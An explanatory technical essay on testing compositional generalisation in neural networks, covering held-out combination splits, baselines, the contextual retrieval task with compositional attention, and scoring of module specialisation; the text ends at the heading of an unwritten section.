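# Toy tasks that test whether a model recombines what it has learned

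## What a test with held-out combinations can show

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. A child who has learned "green" from leaves and frogs, and "triangle" from red and blue blocks, can point to a green triangle the first time they see one. It is hard to tell from a neural network's answers whether it can do the same. A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. With enough weights, it can fit the examples simply by storing them. A correct answer may therefore come from a stored combination, or from parts that the network learned separately and put together. For large language models, the two are very hard to tell apart from outside because the training data are vast and mostly unpublished. So researchers build small synthetic tasks in which they know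 every part and every combination, train a model on some of the combinations, and test it on the others.

### A grid of colours and shapes

Take an invented task. Each picture shows one object in one of four colours and one of four shapes, and the model must name both. That gives sixteen cells, of which training covers twelve:

| | circle | square | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | held out | trained | trained | trained |
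| blue | trained | held out | trained | trained |
| green | trained | trained | held out | trained |
| yellow | trained | trained | trained | held out |

Each colour and each shape is a component, a learned piece that can appear in many combinations. The four cells on the diagonal are held-out combinations. The training data includes no red circle, for example, but it does include a red square, a red triangle, a red star, and circles in three other colours. The grid stands in for any task with separable parts, such as functions applied in sequence, facts joined in one question, or items to retrieve and the contexts that select them.

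Two different models could fit the twelve trained cells perfectly, so their answers on those cells can't distinguish them. In memorisation, the model stores twelve patterns, each with its two-word answer, and makes no separate use of colour or shape. In recomposition, the model works out the colour from some features of the picture and the shape from others, then reports both, so it can answer for a red circle by reusing what it learned from red squares and blue circles.

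Most of the models tested are transformers, networks that read a sequence of symbols and, at each position, mix in information from other positions. A layer is one stage of processing, which computes new numbers from those produced by the stage before. An attention head is the part of a layer that computes how much each position should draw on each of the others. A hidden activation is a number that the network computes on the way from input to output. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A random seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, for instance, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) train tiny transformers with three layers and six heads, and average their scores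 over five seeds.

A single training run can be misleading because results can vary widely with the random seed. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models (image generators that start from noise and remove it step by step) to draw an arrow at a requested angle, then requested angles outside the training range. Of ten seeds, four had an average error below 2 degrees, three were off by 8 to 15 degrees, and three by more than 30.

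### Seen cells, unseen cells, unseen values

The easiest test on the grid uses new pictures of trained cells, such as a red square in a new place and at a new size. This is an in-distribution test, and both the memorising and the recomposing model pass it. A test on the diagonal uses unseen cells made of seen values, such as a red circle. The recomposing model passes this test, but the memorising model fails because it has no pattern stored for that combination. A researcher could also show the model a purple circle or a red hexagon. Neither model can be expected to succeed, because nothing in training connects that colour with the word "purple" or that shape with the word "hexagon", so a failure is not evidence against recomposition.

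Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of test in *Beyond I.I.D.*, a paper on answering questions from databases of facts. Let $S_{train}$ be the set of components that occur anywhere in training, and $S_q$ the set that a test question $q$ uses. An in-distribution test draws questions from the training distribution, with $S_q \subset S_{train}$. A compositional test also requires $S_q \subset S_{train}$, but the particular structure of $q$ does not occur in training. In a zero-shot test, at least one member of $S_q$ lies outside $S_{train}$. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, also require every component in a compositional test to occur in training. If one does not, they class the problem as interpolation or extrapolation rather than composition.

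In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) rank tests by how many attribute values a test case shares with its closest training case. On the colour and shape grid, a seen cell shares two values, a held-out cell one, and a purple hexagon none. A red hexagon also shares one, so the tester still has to check that every value occurs in training. The researchers trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets. Nearly all were perfect on seen combinations, and none generalised properly to unseen values. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared values.

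Their ladder also reveals a problem that a two-attribute grid hides. If size is added as a third attribute and only the small blue cube is held out, a model that has fused size and shape into one unit, "small cube", can still pass, provided training contained small cubes in other colours. A model that fused colour with size, or colour with shape, could also pass, so a pass counts only against a model that stores all three values as one unit. To catch models that fuse pairs, the split must also remove from training every object that shares two values with the small blue cube, so that the closest training case shares only one.

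A model can get every unseen combination of familiar values right and still fail on values outside its training range. Sethi and colleagues trained models on both the position and the rotation of an object, using 75% of the combinations on their grid. The models got both attributes right on all the held-out combinations. When the requested angle lay outside the training range, rotation accuracy was 0%, while position accuracy stayed at 100%. Pooling the two sets of test cases would give an intermediate score that hides this difference.

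### Why a random split cannot separate the explanations

The usual way to test a machine-learning model is to shuffle all the examples and set some aside. On the grid, this method can't show whether a model recombines what it has learned. Suppose the dataset has 100 pictures of each of the sixteen cells and the researcher sets aside a random quarter. The red circle would be missing from training only if all 100 red circles landed in that quarter, and the odds against this are more than $10^{60}$ to one. In practice, then, the test contains only new pictures of cells the model has already seen, and a model with sixteen stored patterns scores the same 100% as one that recomposes. Adding more pictures per cell would make a missing cell even less likely.

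Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, found this happening in a practical task, translating English questions into the database language SQL. The usual split put each question in either training or test, but many questions share the same query apart from the names in it, so most test queries had already occurred in training. They built a system that could only pick a query template from the training set and fill in the names. On the usual split, it scored 95% on questions about restaurants and 80% on questions about university courses, competitive with the best systems of the time. When they instead kept each query, with all its questions, on one side of the split, the system scored 0% on every dataset because it could not produce a new query.

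Scores also fell for the more flexible systems. One that could copy words from the question dropped from 100% to 4% on questions about restaurants, but only from 51% to 32% on flight bookings. Some of what it had learned carried over to new queries, which the old split could not have shown.

Test examples that are nearly the same as training examples also inflate test scores, even if none is an exact copy. *Refnd* (2026) reports on models that predict how strongly short proteins act against microbes. With a random split, a small neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the measured values. The correlation was 0.498 for test proteins with no close relative in the training data and 0.729 for those with a very close relative.

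### Three baselines

A score on held-out combinations means little unless we know what score a method would get without recombining what it has learned. The scores of three such methods are easy to work out by hand.

A constant guess gives the same answer, such as "red square", to every picture. A lookup table returns the stored answer for any trained cell and, in this version, the constant guess for any other cell. The nearest-combination baseline copies the answer of the trained cell that shares the most values with the test picture, breaking ties at random. For a red circle, the other three red shapes and the other three circles all tie.

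The stated rule requires the model to name the colour and shape, with every cell equally common. The last column uses the same grid but a different rule, under which the model must answer "yes" if the colour is red or blue and the shape is a circle or a square, and "no" otherwise. The constant guess for this rule is "no", the more common answer in training.

| Baseline | Trained cells, both words right | Held-out cells, both words right | Held-out cells, colour right | Held-out cells, yes/no rule |
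|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 8% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Lookup table | 100% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Nearest trained combination | 100% | 0% | 50% | 67% |

If the score requires both words to be right, all three methods get zero on the diagonal, so almost any success is informative. If each word is scored separately, the nearest-combination baseline gets 50%, because it always copies exactly one correct value. Under the yes/no rule it gets 67%, because it is always right on the green triangle and the yellow star, whose neighbours are all "no", and right a third of the time on each of the other two. A score of 67% on held-out combinations for such a task is therefore no evidence that a model recombines what it has learned.

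The results of Sethi and colleagues show why it helps to score each attribute separately and compare the scores with a baseline. Their models of position and shape, trained on a quarter of the combinations, scored 98% on position and 13% on shape for held-out combinations. The average is 55.5%, but at most 13% of the pictures can have both attributes right. The shape score is also below the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four shapes. Copying from a training picture at the same position would lower the score in this way, but so would drawing shapes badly. For unseen values, Sethi and colleagues use their own nearest-value baseline. One of their alternative networks scored 11.2% on unseen angles, but the baseline scored the same, so the result is not a sign of extrapolation.

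### Other explanations of a pass or a failure

A model can score well above all three baselines without recomposition. It may have used a shortcut. Under the yes/no rule, for example, answering from colour alone gets all four diagonal cells right, though it gets four of the trained cells wrong. Or the held-out combination may have leaked, because training contained something that looks different but requires the same answer for the same reason. This happens, for example, when two different sequences of functions always give the same output. Pruthi and colleagues found that this explained most of the apparent successes of models trained only on final answers.

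A model may also fail on held-out combinations for reasons other than an inability to recombine what it has learned. It may never have learned one of the components, so that it confuses green with blue even in the combinations it was trained on. The training data may not determine the answer, in which case even a good learner would fail. Researchers disagree about when such a split is still fair. The model may also have made too few passes over the data or seen too little variety in the combinations.

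*Complexity Induction* (Abramov, 2026) describes a test whose answers the training data did not determine. The setting is almost the same as the invented grid, with three shapes, four colours and two held-out cells. But each cell had a single label, such as "red-circle", which the network received as an arbitrary class with no parts. In every run, the network scored above 99% on the trained cells and 0% on the held-out ones. It had no way to learn which unused label belonged to a red circle, so the 0% does not show that it had only memorised the trained cells. Abramov then froze everything except the output layer and retrained that layer with labels that gave partial credit to any class sharing a word with the correct one. Accuracy on the held-out cells rose to 77%. The partial credit supplied the missing link between labels, so this result does not show what the original network could do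 unaided. However, the new output layer could succeed only if the frozen hidden activations already kept colour and shape somewhat separate.

With a different pair of cells held out, the same procedure reached only 41%, with 74% for green circles and 10% for blue triangles. The choice of held-out cells can therefore matter as much as the method, so a test that holds out only one or two cells is unreliable.

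When a model fails on held-out combinations, too little variety in its training data is a particularly plausible cause. For colour and shape, Sethi and colleagues kept the number of pictures about constant and changed how many colours each shape appeared with. Accuracy on held-out combinations was near 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. On the four by four grid, each shape appears with three colours. A diffusion model that failed there might well pass on a larger grid, in which case the small grid would explain the failure. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) removes whole diagonals one after another and finds that accuracy drops sharply once more than half of the combinations are unseen. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and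 Kurimo, 2026) likewise attributes failures on language tasks to a lack of variety in the training sentences, where others had blamed the transformer.

### Where the question came from

The argument behind these tests dates from 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that human abilities are linked. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl", for example, can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book, where one can memorise any part without the rest. The phrase book corresponds to the lookup table of the grid. From systematicity they inferred that thoughts are built from reusable parts, and that neural networks without such structure could not be a theory of the mind. One can dispute that inference, since a network might acquire the structure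 through training, and still accept the challenge of showing a network that behaves systematically and explaining why it does. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, turned this challenge into a very simple experiment. Their components are eight lookup tables, each an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the eight three-bit strings onto themselves, and their combinations are the 64 ordered pairs of tables, applied one after the other.

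They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads symbols one at a time, on the single tables and then on the pairs as well, but withheld two of the eight inputs for every pair. All 64 pairs therefore occurred in training, and the networks were tested on the withheld inputs. This is still harder than recognizing a new picture of a red square, because the tables are arbitrary and the stored outputs of a pair do not include the missing ones. Across 50,000 runs the average score was 19.6%, against 4.6% for a control in which the codes for the pairs had no consistent relation to the tables. About 2% of the runs scored above 80%. Those runs are the interesting ones because a network could score about 50% by elimination and guessing, since six known outputs of a one-to-one mapping leave only two candidates for each withheld input.

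When Liška and colleagues directly supervised the hidden activations, a network that had never trained on a pair answered 96% of all single and paired items correctly, so the network's design was not the obstacle. A thousand reruns from one of the best sets of starting weights did no better than a thousand from one of the worst, so the likely cause of the successful runs was the order of the training tasks and updates, not the starting weights. When they withheld whole pairs, the closest match to the diagonal of the grid, the networks did not generalise well. Even the best networks seem to have learned the code for each pair as a single name and worked out the tables again from the pairs, instead of using their earlier training on the single tables.

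## The contextual retrieval task

The networks of Liška and colleagues mostly failed to reuse what they had learned about single tables, although their design allowed it. In a transformer, the design could be an obstacle, because each attention head learns where to look together with what to copy from there. In *Compositional Attention*, Mittal, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) argue that this fixed pairing stops a network from reusing either part separately. They built a layer without the fixed pairing, called compositional attention, and a small task, contextual retrieval, to compare it with the standard layer.

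### The rule and an example

Each example is a set of objects, and each object is a list of numbers with three parts. Object $i$ has $S$ search features $z_1^i, \dots, z_S^i$, used to find other objects, and $R$ retrieval features $\tilde z_0^i, \dots, \tilde z_{R-1}^i$, which other objects can copy. The last part holds one request $r_s^i$ (a "retrieval preference" in the paper) for each search, which specifies the retrieval feature to copy. Each request is a list of $R$ numbers, with a one at the requested feature and zeros elsewhere.

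For search $s$, the rule first picks the other object whose value on search feature $s$ is closest to that of object $i$:

$$j_s^i = \arg\min_{j \neq i} \left| z_s^i - z_s^j \right|$$

It then copies the requested retrieval feature from that object:

$$v_s^i = \tilde z^{\,j_s^i}_{\,r_s^i}$$

The correct output for object $i$ is a weighted sum of the copied values:

$$y_i = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_s v_s^i$$

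Mittal and colleagues draw all features from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each weight $\alpha_s$ uniformly between −1 and 1. The weights stay fixed for a task, and the network has to learn them from the examples. Training minimises the absolute difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones.

Here is an invented example with three objects, two searches and four retrieval features.

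| Object | Search feature 1 | Search feature 2 | Retrieval feature 0 | Retrieval feature 1 | Retrieval feature 2 | Retrieval feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −1.4 |

Let $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.4$, and suppose that A requests feature 2 for its first search and feature 1 for its second, or (2, 1) for short. On search feature 1, A is 0.3 away from B and 1.2 away from C, so the first search picks B, whose retrieval feature 2 is −0.6. On search feature 2, A is 1.8 away from B and 0.3 away from C, so the second search picks C, whose retrieval feature 1 is 1.1. The output is

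$$y_A = 0.5 \times (-0.6) + (-0.4) \times 1.1 = -0.74.$$

If the requests were (2, 0), the searches would pick the same two objects, but the second search would copy −0.7 and the output would be −0.02. B and C have their own requests and outputs.

### Why a standard head ties one search to one retrieval

Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per object. Attention head $h$ has three learned matrices, which turn each row into a query, a key and a value: $Q_h = XW^q_h$, $K_h = XW^k_h$ and $V_h = XW^v_h$. Its output is

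$$\text{head}_h = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_h K_h^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V_h .$$

The product $Q_h K_h^\top$ scores every object against every other, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Mittal and colleagues call the softmax factor the search, since it determines which objects to draw on. They call the multiplication by $V_h$ the retrieval, since $W^v_h$ determines which features to take from those objects. $Q_h$, $K_h$ and $V_h$ share the subscript $h$, so each head applies its search only to its own values, and a layer with eight heads has eight pairings of a search with a retrieval.

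The motivating example has three questions about objects with a colour, a shape and a location. To answer the first, a network must find an object by its colour and report its shape. For the second, it must find an object by its shape and report its location. If a different head learns each task, the network can search by colour and retrieve a location, but only in separate heads. The third question asks for the location of the object with a certain colour, so it needs a third head that learns both operations again. *Transformer Reconstructed with Dynamic Value Attention* (2025) makes the same complaint about language. It points out that "hot" should contribute one meaning to "water" and another to "girl", but a single head computes only one value for it.

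This picture is somewhat too simple, because a value can carry several features at once. A head could copy all four retrieval features of the nearest object, and later stages of the network could pick out the requested one. Mittal and colleagues concede that heads can blend features, but argue that the pairing stays fixed whatever the heads have learned.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, give a reason to think that even the pairing is looser than that. They rearrange the formula for a whole layer so that the contribution of object $k$ to object $q$ becomes

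$$\left( \sum_{h} a_{h,q,k}\, W^{out}_h W^{value}_h \right) x_k ,$$

where $x_k$ is the list of numbers for object $k$, $a_{h,q,k}$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on it, and $W^{out}_h$ is the part of the layer's final matrix that applies to head $h$. When several heads look at the same object, their value matrices thus merge into one, in proportions that can differ for every pair of objects. A standard layer could in principle reuse its value matrices by mixing them in new proportions.

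They tested transformers on number puzzles modelled on an intelligence test. Each puzzle follows four rules from a list of eight, and they held out a quarter of the rule combinations from training. With enough data and a large enough model, standard attention solved about 80% of the puzzles built on held-out combinations. It did noticeably worse with a single head, where there is nothing to mix. Reaching 80% took tens of millions of training puzzles and networks with several layers, whereas the networks in the contextual retrieval task have one attention layer. Still, the result rules out the strong form of the argument, that standard attention cannot recombine at all.

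### How the new layer chooses a retrieval

Compositional attention keeps the searches and puts the value matrices into a common pool. Each of $S$ searches has its own query and key matrices, as before. The $R$ value matrices belong to no search in particular, and the layer applies every one of them to the result of every search:

$$\text{Retrieval}_{ij} = \text{Search}_i \, V_j$$

Here $i$ numbers the searches and $j$ the value matrices. This gives $R$ candidates per search, and a second attention step chooses among them. For each object, the layer computes a retrieval query $\bar q_i$ from the object's own numbers, with a separate matrix for each search. From each candidate it computes a retrieval key $\bar k_{ij}$, with one matrix for all searches. The weight on candidate $j$ is then

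$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(\bar q_i \cdot \bar k_{ij} / \sqrt{d_r}\right)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\left(\bar q_i \cdot \bar k_{ij'} / \sqrt{d_r}\right)},$$

where $d_r$ is the number of entries in a retrieval query. The output of search $i$ is the sum of its candidates, each multiplied by its weight. As in a standard layer, a final matrix combines the outputs of all the searches. Because an object's own numbers include its requests, the retrieval query can depend on them.

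In the example above, A's first search picks B. If each value matrix has learned to copy one feature, the four candidates are 1.5, 0.4, −0.6 and 0.9, and the third is the one A should retrieve. If the softmax scores are 3 for this candidate and 0 for the others, the softmax gives it a weight of 0.87 and the others 0.04 each, so the search returns −0.40 instead of −0.6. With a score of 6 it returns −0.59. The softmax always blends all four candidates, so the layer has to learn large differences between scores to return nearly the exact value.

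With two searches and four value matrices, the layer can form eight pairings. A standard layer needs eight heads to do the same, each with three matrices, for a total of 24. The new layer needs two matrices for each search and one for each retrieval, for a total of eight, plus the small ones for the second softmax. The standard layer is a special case of the new one, with as many value matrices as searches and each $p_{ij}$ fixed at 1 for $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so that each search uses only its own value matrix.

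### What is new in the held-out settings

With two searches and four retrieval features, an object can carry $4^2 = 16$ different pairs of requests. Call each of them a setting. Mittal and colleagues train on twelve settings and test on four:

| First search requests | Second requests 0 | Second requests 1 | Second requests 2 | Second requests 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature 0 | trained | trained | trained | trained |
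| feature 1 | trained | trained | trained | trained |
| feature 2 | trained | held out | trained | held out |
| feature 3 | trained | held out | trained | held out |

The setting (2, 1) from the worked example is one of the four held-out settings. Both of its halves occur in training. The first search requests feature 2 in (2, 0) and (2, 2), and the second search requests feature 1 in (0, 1) and (1, 1). All eight pairings of a search with a retrieval feature occur in training, so only the combination of the two requests is new in each held-out setting. The components are therefore single requests, each tied to its search, and the test measures whether a network can carry out two familiar requests together for the first time. A network that memorises would learn twelve separate functions, one per training setting, whereas a network that recomposes would handle each request separately and add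 the results.

That is a fair test of recomposition, but it differs from the motivating example, in which the network had never joined the search by colour to the retrieval of location. According to Mila's *Compositional Attention*, a summary on the website of the Montreal institute where the researchers work, training leaves out certain combinations of searches and retrievals. But the split above leaves out no individual pair of a search and a retrieval, so a standard layer with eight heads could devote one head to each pair and train all eight. A failure on this split therefore can't come from a search that was never paired in training with the retrieval it needed.

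The coding of the requests spoils a simple test that holds out the pairing of feature 3 with the second search. In this test, the network would train on the twelve settings in which the second search does not request feature 3, and be tested on (0, 3), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 3). The first search would still request feature 3 in training, so the network would still need to learn how to copy it. But each search has its own four numbers for its request, and the fourth number of the second search would be zero throughout training. The network would learn nothing about what a one in that place means, so its failure would be as uninformative as failing to name a purple circle after training without purple.

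A better version would have one search per example and two codes, one naming the feature to search by and the other the feature to retrieve. With four of each there are sixteen pairs, and holding out the diagonal leaves every code in three trained pairs, as in the grid of colours and shapes. This would match the third question of the motivating example. The new layer might not pass, because although all searches share its value matrices, each search has its own retrieval-query matrix, which would never have been trained to select the held-out feature. Comparing the layer with a variant that uses one retrieval-query matrix for all searches would show whether having separate matrices matters.

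### The losses

Mittal and colleagues compared networks with one attention layer and nearly equal numbers of weights on tasks of three sizes. They excluded each object from its own searches, and passed its numbers on separately because these contain the requests. Standard networks therefore also had the information needed to pick the right feature after the attention step. The table shows the networks' losses, where lower is better. For standard attention, it gives the range over the three head counts tried at each width (the number of activations per object).

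| Searches, retrieval features | Width | Standard, seen | Standard, unseen | New layer, seen | New layer, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 64 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 2, 4 | 128 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 4, 8 | 128 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.93–1.05 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 4, 8 | 256 | 0.54–0.61 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 4, 8 | 512 | 0.24–0.45 | 0.67–0.75 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
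| 4, 16 | 128 | 0.91–0.99 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 4, 16 | 256 | 0.77–0.92 | 0.91–0.98 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 4, 16 | 512 | 0.59–0.77 | 0.81–0.90 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The second row has the cleanest comparison. With two heads, standard attention had a loss of 0.08 on seen settings and 0.95 on unseen ones, while the new layer had losses of 0.08 and 0.37. Both fitted the seen settings equally well, so the difference on unseen ones can't come from one having learned the basic task better. In the other rows, the new layer also has a lower loss on seen settings, which may explain some of its advantage on unseen ones.

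The same row is also evidence against a shortage of heads as the explanation. Two heads were enough to fit eight pairings of search and retrieval, so each must have carried more than one feature. With eight heads, one for every pairing, the loss on unseen settings was again 0.95. In the larger tasks, the highest number of heads also equaled the number of pairings (32 and 64), and it never gave the lowest loss on unseen settings. A standard layer with a head for every pairing still has to work out from the two requests which heads' outputs to use, and it learns to do this only for the settings it was trained on. The new layer probably does better because it makes this choice separately for each search.

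The new layer does not always succeed. With four searches, sixteen retrieval features and width 128, its loss was 0.67 on seen settings and 0.88 on unseen ones. At widths 256 and 512, the loss on unseen settings fell to 0.21 and 0.24, so the small network may just have lacked the capacity to learn the task. Sixteen features and four searches make $16^4 = 65{,}536$ settings, compared with sixteen in the smallest task.

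### What guessing would score

These losses are hard to read without a baseline, and the paper gives none for guessing. But one can estimate it from the way the researchers drew their data, if the loss is a plain mean absolute error. Take a network that always outputs zero. Its error is the average size of the correct output. For given weights and two searches, the output is close to normally distributed with standard deviation $\sqrt{\alpha_1^2 + \alpha_2^2}$, and the mean size of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times its standard deviation. Averaged over weights between −1 and 1, the square root comes to 0.765, so

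$$E|y| \approx 0.80 \times 0.765 \approx 0.61.$$

For four searches, the same calculation gives about 0.90.

Two other baselines follow from the same assumptions. The nearest-combination baseline treats an unseen setting as a trained one that shares one of its two requests, for example by answering (2, 1) as if it were (2, 0). In the worked example this gives −0.02 instead of −0.74. Its average error is $E|\alpha| \times E|v - v'| \approx 0.5 \times 1.13 \approx 0.56$, where $v$ and $v'$ are two unrelated features. A network whose outputs have the right spread but are unrelated to the correct answer would have an average error of about 0.86.

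On the smallest task, standard attention does worse than all three baselines, with a loss of 0.89 to 1.00 on unseen settings. It produced sizeable wrong numbers there, and always outputting zero would have scored better. This fits a network that learned each of the twelve settings as a whole. The new layer, at 0.28 and 0.37, beats the nearest-combination baseline, which is good evidence that it carries over both requests at least some of the time. But at width 128, its loss on unseen settings is still more than four times its loss on seen ones. On the largest task, its loss of 0.88 is about what always guessing zero would score.

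The estimate of 0.61 is an average over possible weights, though, and each task has one fixed draw. With two weights near 1 or −1, guessing zero can give a loss of up to 1.13, and the loss exceeds 0.89 in about one draw out of ten. Some draws may have been large. On the largest task, the narrowest standard networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on seen settings, above the estimated 0.90 for guessing zero, even though training should at least have taught them to output zero. Either the weights there were larger than average or the loss has a different scale. Dividing each loss by the error of guessing zero for the same weights would have removed this uncertainty.

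In three rows for the new layer, the loss is lower on unseen settings than on seen ones (0.47 against 0.48, 0.18 against 0.31, and 0.21 against 0.39). The first difference is negligible, but the other two are large, and Mittal and colleagues don't explain them. New settings should not be easier than practised ones for the same network. The two columns may come from different training runs, one on all the settings and an easier one on only some of them. If those runs also had different weights $\alpha_s$, the two losses would not be on the same scale. The differences could also be due to chance in the training runs.

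Mittal and colleagues report these losses without any spread over random seeds, so it is hard to judge which differences are due to chance. They give the spread for most of their other experiments, and it can be wide. On questions about the relation between two objects in a picture, standard attention with four heads had an accuracy of 84.4% with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and the new layer with two value matrices had 88.2% with 3.2 points. A lead of that size could easily be due to chance. On contextual retrieval, the new layer had a lower loss on unseen settings than every standard network of the same width in all eight rows, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences, such as the one between 0.28 at width 64 and 0.37 at width 128, may well be.

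### Averaged plots of the choices

To see whether the new layer recombines its parts, Mittal and colleagues took a network trained on some of the settings and plotted the average weight $p_{ij}$ that each search put on each retrieval in the second softmax. The averages were about even over all possible settings but uneven over the trained ones. Over the held-out settings, the pattern switched and became more pronounced. The researchers took this as a sign that the layer specialises and recombines retrievals selectively.

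The split alone would produce much of this pattern. Here is how often each search requests each feature in the twelve trained and the four held-out settings:

| | Feature 0 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search, trained | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| First search, held out | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second search, trained | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second search, held out | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
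| Both together, trained | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Both together, held out | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Consider a layer that always selects exactly the requested feature. In the trained settings, its first search puts an average weight of 33% each on features 0 and 1, and 17% each on features 2 and 3. In the held-out settings, the averages are 0%, 0%, 50% and 50%. Over all sixteen settings each feature gets 25%. The averages switch and sharpen although the layer does the same thing throughout, because the held-out settings contain different requests. (This is also a mismatch in component coverage, which Pruthi and colleagues measure with a divergence between the two distributions.)

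With a different split, the same perfect layer would produce no visible pattern in such a plot. If the four held-out settings were (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), each search would have to retrieve each feature three times in the twelve trained settings and once in the four held-out ones, so all the averages would be 25%.

A layer can also produce the right averages while choosing wrongly. If the first search in the held-out settings retrieved feature 3 whenever the request was for feature 2, and vice versa, every choice would be wrong but the averages would still be 50% and 50%. The averages would also be the same if the search always blended the two features equally. The plot does rule out a layer that ignores the requests, since such a layer's averages would hardly change from one set of settings to another.

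Another kind of plot in the paper is more informative because it separates the results by requested feature. Each row is a requested feature, each column is a learned retrieval, and each cell shows the average weight on that retrieval when the rule calls for that feature. If one cell holds nearly all of a row's weight, the layer must have favored that retrieval almost every time, because no single weight can exceed 1. Mittal and colleagues show such plots for one search with two features, one search with four, and two searches with four, and in these the retrievals mostly match the requested features one to one. The order is arbitrary, so the third value matrix may serve feature 0 without harm.

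Even a perfect match does not by itself show recombination. A single search has no joint settings, so the two single-search plots show specialisation but no new combination. To support a claim about recombination, the plot should cover only the held-out settings. The weights also don't show what a value matrix contains. The matrix chosen for feature 2 might carry other features too, and later stages of the network might depend on them. A more direct test would be to remove that matrix and check whether only the requests for feature 2 fail.

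When the layer fails on new settings, the weights could also help show whether the fault lies in the value matrices or in the choice among them. Researchers at ServiceNow AI Research separated these two causes in other modular networks by also scoring each network on the best path through its modules. Many of the networks then did well on new combinations, so the main fault lay in the choice of path. On contextual retrieval this check could mislead, because four searches with sixteen candidates each give 65,536 paths, and when the output is a single number, one of them will be close to the right answer by chance. It would be safer to find the best value matrix for each request on the trained settings, and then use that choice on the held-out ones.

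The retrievals did not specialise in at least one run, on a task with one search and four features. Mittal and colleagues plot this run as a failure case. Their explanation is that training can settle on a poor solution because nothing in it pushes the value matrices to differ from each other, and the layer has to learn the matrices and the choice among them at the same time. They write that specialisation sometimes does not occur, but do not say in how many runs. Counting those runs would require a numerical score for each run, and Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie later defined such scores in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022).

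## Scoring specialisation when the true rules are known

Checking whether a network's modules match the parts of a task requires knowing what those parts are. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal and colleagues therefore generate their data from $R$ known rules and build networks with $R$ modules. In a perfectly specialised network, each rule has its own module, and their scores measure how far a trained network falls short of that.

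### One label, one rule

In the simplest version of the data, an example consists of two numbers and a label that names the rule. The label $c$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to $R$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correct output is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2 .$$

Each rule has its own fixed pair of coefficients, which the network must learn. Suppose rule 1 has coefficients 2 and −1, and rule 2 has 0.5 and 1. For the numbers 1 and 3, the correct output $y$ is −1 under rule 1 and 3.5 under rule 2. In a second form of the task, the network only has to give the sign of $y$.

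Mittal and colleagues also made a version for attention and one for recurrent networks. The attention version resembles the contextual retrieval task, but a single label fixes the two searches, the features to retrieve, and their weights. In the recurrent version, a rule is a way of updating a running state, and the label can change at every step. The network always receives the label as input, so it never has to infer which rule applies.

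### Four degrees of help with the routing

In a modular network, module $m$ computes an output $\hat y_m$, and the network's answer is the weighted sum $\sum_m p_m \hat y_m$. The weights $p_m$, called activations, add up to 1. Choosing them is known as routing. The four models differ in how much help they get with it:

| Model | Name in the paper | Where the activations come from |
|---|---|---|
| One large network | Monolithic | There are no modules to weight |
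| Learned routing | Modular | Each module computes its own from the two numbers and the label |
| Routing by label only | Modular-op | A separate function computes them from the label alone |
| Supplied routing | GT-Modular ("ground truth") | The module with the same number as the rule gets 1, the rest get 0 |

Comparing learned routing with routing by the label alone shows whether the two numbers interfere with the network's choice of module. Comparing routing by the label alone with supplied routing shows how much worse the network does when it has to find the assignment itself. All four models have roughly the same number of weights.

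Mittal and colleagues prove that, given enough capacity, each model in the table can compute everything that the models below it can. The monolithic network could therefore compute the same function as the one with supplied routing. If it does worse, training probably failed to find that solution, although a network of fixed size could also have too little capacity.

Every module receives the label along with the numbers, so one module could learn all $R$ rules. A network that always averaged four such modules equally would answer perfectly without any specialisation. Accuracy therefore can't measure specialisation, which has to be scored from the activations instead.

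### The five scores

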